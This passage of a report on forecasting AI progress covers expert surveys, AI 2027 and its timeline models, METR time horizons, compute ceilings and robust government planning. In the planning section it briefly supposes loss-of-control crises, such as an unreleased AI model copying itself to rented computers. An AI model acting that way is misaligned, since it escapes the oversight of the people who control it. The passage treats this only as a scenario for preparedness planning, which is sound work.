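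The same experts forecast much slower growth after that, with a median date of 2030 for an 80% horizon of eight hours. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 implies a doubling time of about 39 months. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from the Mythos estimate, it would pass eight hours in early 2027. The two medians come from separate questions, so any given expert may not have expected such an abrupt slowdown. Some may also have doubted that METR's tasks could measure horizons that long. Still, an analyst who used the 2030 date would be assuming a sharp slowdown, even if they never said so.

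*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives a more systematic record, covering forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that were resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But both groups underestimated AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that superforecasters underestimated it more. Both groups also overestimated improvements in climate technology, so their errors on AI did not come from a general tendency to underestimate technological progress.

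These misses all concern what AI can do in mathematics, programming or other tests. Nobody can yet score the panel's forecasts for jobs or economic growth in 2030. Its electricity forecast does not look low compared with others. The median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030, and Berkeley Lab's reference case implies about the same, though the two are not independent because the survey showed respondents the laboratory's earlier forecast. The results in the institute's posts may also be the most surprising ones, so a full score across all resolved LEAP questions could be more favourable.

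### Adjusting expert weights

The evidence is strong enough to treat the experts' 14% probability of rapid progress as more likely too low than too high, but it does not show by how much. Expecting AI to reach a programming score several years later than it did does not justify raising the 14% to 28% or 50%, because the rapid scenario also requires excellent robots, novels and business managers. An analyst can give more weight to fast progress in mathematics and software without doing the same for robotics or for how quickly firms adopt AI.

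The record can also change how much to trust different experts. Suppose an analyst initially trusts two people equally, one of whom gave a 20% chance of an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, while the other gave 3%. Once AI has solved one, the analyst can update the odds in favour of the first person:

new odds = old odds × (20% / 3%)

The odds go from even to about 7 to 1, so the first person would get 87% of the weight. That is too much weight if this person gives high probabilities to everything, and checking for this requires their forecasts of events that did not happen. Multiplying the odds again for every new mathematical result would also be wrong. Three questions with the same ratio would produce odds of about 300 to 1, but they would provide much less than three times the evidence because they all depend largely on how fast AI is improving at mathematics.

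Recruiting more people from a particular profession would probably do little to improve the weights. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, but wide disagreement within each group. When people answered matters more. The economists finished in February 2026, before most of that year's advances. Panellists revise their views slowly. Between the first survey and the eighth, the average expert's rating of AI's likely impact on society by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. About three-quarters of the participants who answered both times changed their rating by no more than one point.

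The survey's probabilities apply to its own scenarios and can't simply be transferred to other sets. In the British Slow Burn scenario, AI in 2030 does some technical work that would take an experienced person days, which puts it between LEAP's slow and moderate scenarios. An official who gave Slow Burn the economists' 39% for slow progress would be using the probability of a different scenario. To weight the British set, someone would have to show a panel its five descriptions and ask which would best match what happens.

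Until then, an analyst can use the economists' figures as one estimate and compare them with the break-even probability for the decision. If the break-even probability is 5%, the economists' 14% for rapid progress already exceeds it, and a higher estimate would not change the decision. If it is 25%, the decision depends on how much the analyst adjusts the 14% for the experts' track record.

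## Testing a trajectory against models, physical limits and outcomes

Analysts who doubt the experts' figures can build a computer model to estimate a trajectory's probability, though the result depends on the inputs they choose. They can also check whether the trajectory needs more chips or electricity than the world will have, and compare its projections for the early years with what happened.

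### How a simulation produces a probability

In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, the modeller gives each uncertain input a range of values and decides how likely each value is. A computer draws a value for every input, calculates when AI would reach a milestone, and repeats this thousands of times. If 3,000 of 10,000 runs reach the milestone by the end of 2028, the model's estimated chance of reaching it by then is 30%.

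The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published a model simple enough to work through by hand. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses it to forecast when the *automated coder* will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. Because an uplift of 1 means no help, the model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate.

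Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The table shows how many months this growth takes with other inputs, chosen here for illustration.

| Uplift at the start | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
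|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18 | 26 | 42 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 3 | 11 | 16 | 26 |

If all nine cases are equally likely, the chance of an automated coder within two years is five in nine, or 56%. If an analyst considers the 8-month doubling time impossible, six cases remain and the chance rises to five in six, or 83%, without any new evidence about AI.

There is little evidence for these inputs. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. With a 5-month doubling time, starting from 1.04 gives 44 months and starting from 4 gives 13 months.

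A simulation's *median year* is the year by which half of its runs have reached the milestone, while its *most likely year* is the year in which the most runs reach it. Suppose 25% of runs reach a milestone in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and the rest later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the model gives a 75% chance that the milestone will not arrive in 2027. The two years often differ in technology forecasts because a milestone can be delayed for decades but cannot arrive earlier than today.

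### "AI 2027" and its accelerating curve

The AI Futures Project published the best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI becomes superintelligent. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, explains that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Other members had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", with about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

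The group also published the simulations behind its dates. One method extrapolated METR's time horizons until they reached the length of task a superhuman coder would need to handle. In some runs the horizon doubled at a constant rate, and in others each doubling took less time than the one before. Eli Lifland, another member of the group, originally gave this accelerating growth a 45% chance, not counting any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

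In June 2025, titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* criticized these simulations. Much of the critique concerned the accelerating curve. As with the OECD's 10% rule, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so the curve can largely determine the date by itself. The next table uses illustrative numbers to show how long it takes to reach a horizon of 10,000 minutes, about a month of full-time work, if the first doubling takes 5 months.

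| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 47 months | 31 months |
| 15 seconds | 76 months | 40 months |
| 15 thousandths of a second | 126 months | 47 months |

A starting horizon 60,000 times shorter delays the result by more than six years if the doubling time is constant, but by little more than a year with the accelerating curve. The accelerating forecast therefore depends mostly on the shape of the curve and barely on what AI can do today.

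Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding them, but did not accept that the mistakes overturned their main conclusions. They still thought accelerating growth was plausible, and argued that publishing a flawed model was better than hiding the reasoning behind their dates, because others could then criticise that reasoning. Lifland had already released a revised model when the critique appeared, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

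Publishing the code let outsiders test the disputed assumption. *The practical value of flawed models* also calls the curve suspicious and reports setting the curve's probability to about zero before running the simulation. The data available in 2025 supported the critics on this point. METR found that constant exponential growth fitted its results up to March 2025 much better than an accelerating hyperbola.

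The model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for errors that nobody had found yet. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. Three months later he was forecasting a system more advanced than a superhuman coder for 2027. If that forecast is right, the model's original date was too late.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

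In December 2025, the group replaced its simulations with a new model that included power shortages, slow data-centre construction and a limited supply of chips. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than before. 一色, a Japanese technology editor, had thought the original scenario close to fortune-telling, but recommended the new version as material for thought experiments.

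By April 2026 the forecast dates were moving earlier again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. After METR tested new models on a larger set of tasks, both forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo's fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's from 5.5 to 4.5.

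Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he requires of an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a 4-month doubling time, that change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months. Readers who saw only the new median could not tell how much of the shift came from faster progress and how much from the lower requirement.

The August update moved the medians only slightly. By then the group had three ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo found that all three gave nearly the same date and became somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, so the agreement may partly reflect his own expectations.

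The group also clarified in August that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically possible. The forecasts are therefore conditional, and an overall probability has to account for a possible deliberate slowdown. If a milestone has a 60% chance in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 0.75 × 60% = 45%.

### The November 2026 update

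In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in the group's next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027. They use the term roughly for the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

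Lifland and colleagues were influenced most by METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed, with AI responsible for roughly 80% of the change. They concluded from this that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

Fewer than 400 of the model's 10,000 runs reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by that date. Keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the median later, because the remaining runs had slower growth. The filtered model was then compared with several simpler methods.

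| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own estimate | Mid-2028 |

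Filtering works well if the model is right and only its inputs are uncertain. But a result that had less than a 4% chance under the model is also a reason to doubt the model. Suppose an analyst was 80% confident in the model and thought the result had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. The odds after the result are 0.8 × 4% to 0.2 × 30%, which leaves the analyst about 35% confident in the model. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

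The methods also rely heavily on data from one company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers a speed-up of 1.3-fold to 3-fold possible. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Both would make the speed-up look too large. But METR thinks its estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

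AI's share of the speed-up matters as much as the size of the speed-up. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of it, the 1.7 falls to about 1.4 or less. That figure would have been less unlikely under the August model, and the surviving runs would probably give later dates.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post about these forecasts, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Zvi thinks the forecasters should have updated their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal progress, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as a baseline. Zvi thinks a plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027 is as bad as one that assumes they can't happen then.

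### What a physical ceiling can rule out

A trajectory that requires large training runs also has to be physically possible. In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by 2030. Their central estimates were as follows.

| Limit | Largest training run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Electricity for the data centres | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
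| Production of AI chips | 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Data to train on | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Latency, the time signals need to pass through the model | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP |

A run has to satisfy all four limits, so the lowest, electricity, sets the ceiling at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the figure Google DeepMind uses in its safety plan. All four estimates are highly uncertain, and the uncertainty about electricity depends partly on whether developers can spread one run over data centres in several regions.

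To turn electricity into a number of operations, an analyst multiplies the power supply by the chips' efficiency, the share of their capacity in use and the length of the run. Suppose data centres draw 5 GW, the chips perform 3 × 10¹² operations per second for each watt (overheads included), developers use 40% of that capacity and the run lasts 200 days:

5 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 1.73 × 10⁷ ≈ 10²⁹ FLOP

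Doubling the power supply, the efficiency or the duration would double the ceiling.

If the current trend continues, training compute would reach that ceiling in 2029. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the ceiling is 400 times higher. Fivefold annual growth would reach it in 3.7 years, by spring 2029, and fourfold growth would reach it in late 2029. Sustaining either rate through 2030 would require more electricity than the central estimate allows.

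Such a ceiling can show that a scenario is inconsistent. If a scenario includes a run of 10³¹ FLOP in 2030, its writers have to explain where 50 times the estimated power supply would come from. But runs of 10²⁷, 10²⁸ and 10²⁹ FLOP all fit under the ceiling, so it can't show which is most likely. That depends on what investors will pay for and what developers choose to build. Anthropic, for example, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models.

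The ceiling also applies to physical operations rather than capability. Better algorithms can make up for missing compute, so an analyst can reject a scenario's compute figures as impossible and still think the AI systems it describes are likely.

If modellers build a ceiling on compute into a simulation and delete every run that hits it, they also discard the rapid algorithmic progress in some of those runs, so their forecast of progress is too slow. They can avoid this by keeping those runs and slowing their growth in compute.

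Physical limits probably matter less over the next year or so. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months. Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

### Comparing trajectories with outcomes

In a *back-test*, an analyst compares a trajectory or method with known results, without adjusting it to fit them. The British scenarios cite a 180-fold rise in time horizons from March 2024 to February 2026, which allows a quick test of the OECD's 7-month doubling time. That is 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one about every 3.1 months.

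The February figure of 12 hours is very uncertain, but even the low end of its confidence interval is too high to fit the slower rate. The low end, 5 hours, gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, and the high end, 66 hours, gives 2.3 months.

METR's latest results point to a similar pace. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update found the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finishing tasks that take a person about a working week. The table compares that week, taken as 40 hours at 50% success, with the horizons projected by the OECD's four rules, which start from GPT-5's 3.5 hours in October 2025 and run for 13 months.

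| Rule | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| One more doubling, then a plateau | 7 hours |
| Each doubling takes 30% longer | 11 hours |
| Constant at 7 months | 13 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 14 hours |
| METR's update | About 40 hours |

Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025 adds less than four hours to any of the four projections. The horizon has therefore grown more than even the OECD's fastest rule projected. This is little evidence of whether growth is still accelerating, because the last three rules have barely had time to diverge. The main error was in the starting growth rate. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, its 2026 pace, it would double about 15.6 times by mid-2030, slightly more than in the OECD's accelerating scenario.

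The British scenarios are harder to test. They describe 2030 without giving values for earlier years, and progress continues until 2028 even in the two slow ones, so data from 2026 can't distinguish between the five.

There are good reasons to treat the 40-hour figure with caution. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the previous task set as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours with those tasks are unreliable. The November update adds much longer tasks, so part of the increase since GPT-5 could come from the change in tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

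The hours are also easy to misread because METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and they usually take longer than a colleague who already knows the code. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the sample of people is small and biased and that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score all of the tasks, and few carry a penalty for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace human workers.

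That criticism of the trend goes too far. *METR Time Horizons* points out that the Epoch index, which combines many other tests, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. But both measures could reach their limits without AI being able to do most jobs. In METR's November update, models did worse on work that needs judgement. The models designed new tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

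### Results from real work

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents complete real assignments. From these data, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths that other analysts infer from test scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and those in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times as long.

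Part of the gap comes from how METR times people, since an expert in the field may finish a task up to ten times as fast as the people METR hires. Even after a tenfold correction, the inferred horizons are three or four times too long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

OpenAI's results on longer tasks look different. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports the share of research assignments that agents completed without human help.

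| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents succeeded more often on tasks of 4 to 8 hours than they had on tasks of 2 to 4 hours in March, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Their October success rate was 11 points lower on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. If it fell another 11 points for tasks of 8 to 16 hours, it would be 24%, about the same as for tasks of 2 to 4 hours in March. The task length would then have doubled twice in seven months, close to METR's pace.

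These figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and the last step is a guess about tasks with no published results. They are still compatible with Naam's findings, because agents' ability to finish long tasks some of the time may be improving much faster than their reliability on short ones. An assessment of AI research should probably use the faster trend, because researchers can discard failed attempts. The 80% figures are more appropriate for work where each failure is costly, such as running a payment system.

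### How "AI 2027" has scored

The AI Futures Project regularly compares events with its scenario and expresses the result as a pace. If developments that take 12 months in the scenario take 16 months in reality, the pace is 75%. At that pace, a milestone that the scenario places 20 months after publication would arrive after about 27 months. At a pace of 60%, it would arrive after about 33. The automated coder would therefore arrive in mid-2027 at the faster pace and in early 2028 at the slower one.

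In April 2026 the group put the pace at about 65%, and in August at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. Individual measures varied widely. At the time of the April estimate, AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The group says this is partly because it has since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting point. AI companies' revenue later rose above the scenario's figures.

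*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* considers the story's chapter for early 2026, on the automation of coding, very accurate. The chapter for the middle of the year was mostly wrong. China's government had not merged the country's AI projects as the story described, and the leading American companies had not made themselves secure against sophisticated criminals. The group's largest numerical error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI.

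In the November update, AI's contribution to the speed of research is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, if METR's estimates are right. Earlier in the year, it had been far behind the scenario. AI's contribution did grow quickly in 2026, but the group also switched from its own estimate to one it derived from METR's report, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

*AI 2027* has described 2026 better than the OECD's scenarios have, at least for coding and the pace of AI research. It has done worse on politics, security and the length of real-world tasks that AI can reliably complete. This record gives an agency some evidence for using the scenario to plan for automated software development, but it doesn't support the scenario's account of how governments will respond.

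The group grades its own predictions, and in August it dropped some old predictions from the review and left out the Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. Its explanations are open and reasonable, but a forecaster who picks the measures after seeing the results can unintentionally improve the score. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to test influential AI models and compare their predictions with outcomes, as already happens in climate modelling and economic forecasting. For *AI 2027*, an outside reviewer could choose the measures and the averaging rule before the 2027 results come in.

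## Planning without scenario probabilities

Even when a trajectory has matched events so far, as *AI 2027* has for coding, there is no agreed probability that it will continue to do so. Planners who have to act anyway can use *robust decision making*, which means looking for a policy that gives acceptable results in many futures and identifying the futures in which it would fail. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes this approach for policies whose effects last for decades.

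### The method step by step

Lempert and colleagues begin by listing the available actions, the uncertainties outside the planners' control, the measures of success, and the relationships that link them. A computer model then calculates how each policy would turn out in each future. Suppose a health service is deciding how many radiologists to train while AI gets better at reading scans. The steps below use invented details.

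1. List the policies. The service could train as many radiologists as it does now, a fifth fewer or half as many.
2. Run each policy through many futures, varying how accurate AI becomes, how soon hospitals adopt it and how many scans patients need.
3. Find where each policy fails. Training half as many might leave long waiting lists in every future where adoption takes more than eight years.
4. Revise the policy. The service could train a fifth fewer but keep the teaching posts, so that it can expand again quickly.
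5. Set observable triggers for changing course. The service might restore the training places if AI reads less than a third of scans by 2029.

The planners then test the revised policy in the same way, often several times. In a demonstration on global sustainable development, Lempert and colleagues found that no fixed strategy was robust. They tried strategies that respond to milestones, searched for the future in which a promising one did worst, and then tried an adaptive strategy they called Safety Valve.

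The method uses far more futures than published sets of AI scenarios contain. Lempert and colleagues recommend hundreds to millions, while the OECD has four main scenarios and the British government has five. Lempert's group thinks leaving out a future that matters is worse than including an impossible one, because planners can examine any future that proves decisive and discard it if it is implausible.

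But planners have to judge likelihood to decide what is implausible. Lempert and colleagues, for example, would limit the set of futures using the knowledge that economic growth averaged over the century is "unlikely to exceed four percent" a year. A planner who applied that limit today would remove the futures in which AI brings the fastest long-run growth before testing any policy against them.

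### A worked example

An agency has to choose between light and heavy preparation for advanced AI. Light preparation costs nothing if progress is slow, 3 if it continues and 20 if it is fast, because fast progress would catch the agency unready. Heavy preparation costs 4, 4 and 6. The *regret* of a policy is the gap between its result and the best result available in the same scenario:

regret = cost of the policy − lowest cost available in that scenario

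| | Slow | Continuing | Fast | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of light preparation | 0 | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of heavy preparation | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Regret of light preparation | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Regret of heavy preparation | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Under the statistician Leonard Savage's *minimax regret* rule, a planner picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is heavy preparation, whose largest regret is 4, compared with 14 for the alternative. According to Lempert and colleagues, Savage meant the rule as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about the probabilities but agree that some policy's worst loss would be acceptably small.

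Climate economists use the rule too. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of models that combine the economy and the climate, cites a study that used it to choose how much to invest in agricultural research across several socio-economic scenarios. According to the survey, a related rule that compares only each policy's worst result is often too conservative. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies robust decision making to several such models without assigning them probabilities.

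Another planner might count the scenarios in which each policy has the lowest cost. Light preparation does in two of the three. The next table shows the results of both rules if someone adds two more fast scenarios with the same costs, or drops the fast scenario.

| Scenarios in the set | Choice by minimax regret | Choice by counting |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, continuing, fast | Heavy (4 against 14) | Light (best in 2 of 3) |
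| Slow, continuing and three fast | Heavy (4 against 14) | Heavy (best in 3 of 5) |
| Slow, continuing | Light (0 against 4) | Light (best in 2 of 2) |

The evidence about AI is the same in every row. The count gives every scenario equal weight, so adding two more fast scenarios raises the weight on fast progress from a third to three-fifths. Repeating a scenario doesn't change minimax regret, but a scenario with a 1% chance counts as much as one with a 60% chance, and dropping a scenario has the same effect as giving it zero probability. Choosing the scenarios therefore affects the result in some of the ways that assigning probabilities would.

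With explicit probabilities, the choice would be close, even though comparing 4 with 14 makes it look easy. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. If those figures applied here, light preparation would cost 4.21 on average and heavy preparation 4.28, so the agency would be almost exactly at the break-even probability.

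Minimax regret also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose someone proposes closing the agency's emergency unit, which would save 12 in the slow scenario but cost 3 in the continuing one and 40 in the fast one. Heavy preparation now has a regret of 16 in the slow scenario, because the agency could have saved 12 and instead spent 4. The largest regrets become 14 for light preparation, 16 for heavy preparation and 34 for closing the unit. The rule therefore selects light preparation instead of heavy once closing the unit is on the list, even though it rejects closing the unit.

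Lempert and colleagues warn that the rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters, and that people in a group can manipulate the result by lying about the weight they give to each future. They therefore use regret to search for weaknesses and leave the decision to people, who should know which futures their choice has "implicitly classed as unimportant". In the example, an agency that chose light preparation would have to say openly that it was accepting a loss of 14 if progress is fast.

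### Splitting one scenario into two

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared rules for choosing without probabilities by studying their axioms. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that every plausible rule is sensitive to how people divide the future into scenarios.

For the proof, suppose there are two scenarios and nobody has any idea which is likelier. Policy A is worth 2 in the first scenario and 1 in the second, while policy B is worth 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Neither has an advantage, so a planner should be indifferent between them. Now split the second scenario into two identical versions and add a policy C.

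| Policy | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2a | Scenario 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If splitting a scenario makes no difference, A and B are still equally good. B and C have the same values in a different order, so they are equally good too, which makes A and C equally good. But C is never worse than A and is better in scenario 2a, so a sensible planner would prefer C.

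At least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Gustafsson rejects the assumption that splitting a scenario makes no difference and keeps the others. Adding an exact duplicate of a scenario doesn't change the ranking under minimax regret, but the rule violates two of the other assumptions. Adding a policy can change how the others are ranked, and two policies can be ranked equally even when one is never worse and sometimes better.

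Planners could avoid arbitrary divisions if they had a principle for deciding when two scenarios count as different. Gustafsson considers treating them as different whenever some possible policy would have different results in them, but expects this to produce an enormous number of scenarios. Robust decision making, which uses thousands of computer runs, comes closer to that number than a set of five stories does. But someone still has to choose the range of each input, and a wider range for fast progress will produce more fast futures.

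### The capability-based planning pilot

Mengesha and colleagues apply robust decision making to four classes of AI crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. They ask what a government would need to be able to do in each crisis, and which abilities would help in many of them.

Within each class, Mengesha and colleagues vary three features, each with two possible values. For cyberattacks, these are whether anyone intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The features give eight combinations per class, or 32 in all, though the library has only 28 or 29 scenarios. If several candidate scenarios fit a combination, the researchers choose the most severe one.

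Each capability pairs an action with a target, such as cutting off an AI system already in use. For each scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the crisis creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score the capability's effectiveness and harmful side effects on three-point scales. A government can then apply whichever decision rule suits its aims.

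| Decision rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst case | It is load-bearing in a scenario that threatens human existence |

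Mengesha and colleagues have rated 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. Under the decisive-only rule, however, mobilising institutions counted in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off AI systems in use counted in 32%, the highest share. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a government that had built 11 of them might still fail. The team treats the rankings as tentative and presents them mainly to show how the method works.

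They argue for leaving out weights because governments can say what a response would require more reliably than how likely a crisis is. Adding weights would bring back the predictions that the method is meant to avoid. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented computers. Officials can work out who would notice, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers it would need, without knowing whether this will happen. If most decision rules also give similar rankings, as in the pilot, a government could start work before settling its disputes over likelihood and risk.

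That is a good argument for listing capabilities, but a weaker one for ranking them by the share of scenarios in which they help. Each class has the same number of combinations, so each gets about a quarter of the weight, even if officials think cyberattacks are far more likely than the rest. One of the three features in the loss-of-control class is whether AI has already begun improving itself. By design, half the combinations in that class assume that it has, so a very fast trajectory is weighted as if it had a 50% chance of happening.

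The preference for severe cases pushes the library further in the same direction, and most of its scenarios are closer to the British Take-Off scenario than to Slow Burn. Slow Burn is the only one of the five British futures in which most of the library's scenarios could not happen. The results are therefore more useful to a government that already wants to prepare for fast progress than to one deciding how much to spend on preparing.

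Mengesha and colleagues concede that without weights "library composition becomes the implicit weighting", so they prefer to choose the features openly in advance. They cite the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national emergency planning. Twelve involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Declaring the features lets critics see such a bias and recalculate the rankings with different weights, though it does not remove the bias.

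The label "no-regret" is also too strong. A capability can receive it no matter how expensive it is, because the scale for side effects puts purely financial and operational costs in its lowest category. A government that built an expensive system for shutting down data centres and never used it might well regret the spending. The label fits some of the cheaper proposals better, such as deciding now which institution would lead the response to each class of crisis.

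### Stress tests and triggers

The pilot covers which capabilities a government should have, but not when to fund them. The Government Office for Science addresses timing with a stress test, in which officials test a policy against all five British scenarios. They ask what would help or hinder the policy in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or change today. They also ask what they could measure to tell which scenario is emerging.

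Officials can find a policy's weaknesses without a forecast, but they need some judgement of likelihood to decide whether a weakness is worth fixing. The office suggests they might prioritise actions that several scenarios have in common, which favours outcomes that appear in more than one scenario. Progress slows in two of its scenarios and takes off in only one, so a measure useful only in the slow scenarios could qualify but one useful only in Take-Off could not. A companion exercise on unexpected shocks is for "low probability, high impact events", so officials have to judge probability before they can choose a shock.

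Besides the several-week software project, Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans if more than half of AI research is automated. They don't want such events to set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that researchers expected to stay hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy much.

A vague trigger also leaves room for dispute. AI systems have translated a 500,000-line codebase in under two weeks, which would take one person far longer. Yet METR's November 2026 estimate of the 50% time horizon was only about one working week. Officials could reach opposite conclusions about whether the software trigger has been met, unless the agency has specified the kind of project and the success rate.

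A trigger must also come early enough. If preparation takes L months, the time horizon doubles every D months and the danger begins at a certain horizon, the agency has to start by the time AI reaches

trigger horizon = dangerous horizon / 2^(L/D)

Suppose the danger begins at 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The table gives the latest safe trigger at METR's long-run pace and at its 2026 pace.

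| Time needed to prepare | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1,100 hours | 630 hours |
| 12 months | 610 hours | 200 hours |
| 24 months | 186 hours | 20 hours |
| 48 months | 17 hours | 12 minutes |

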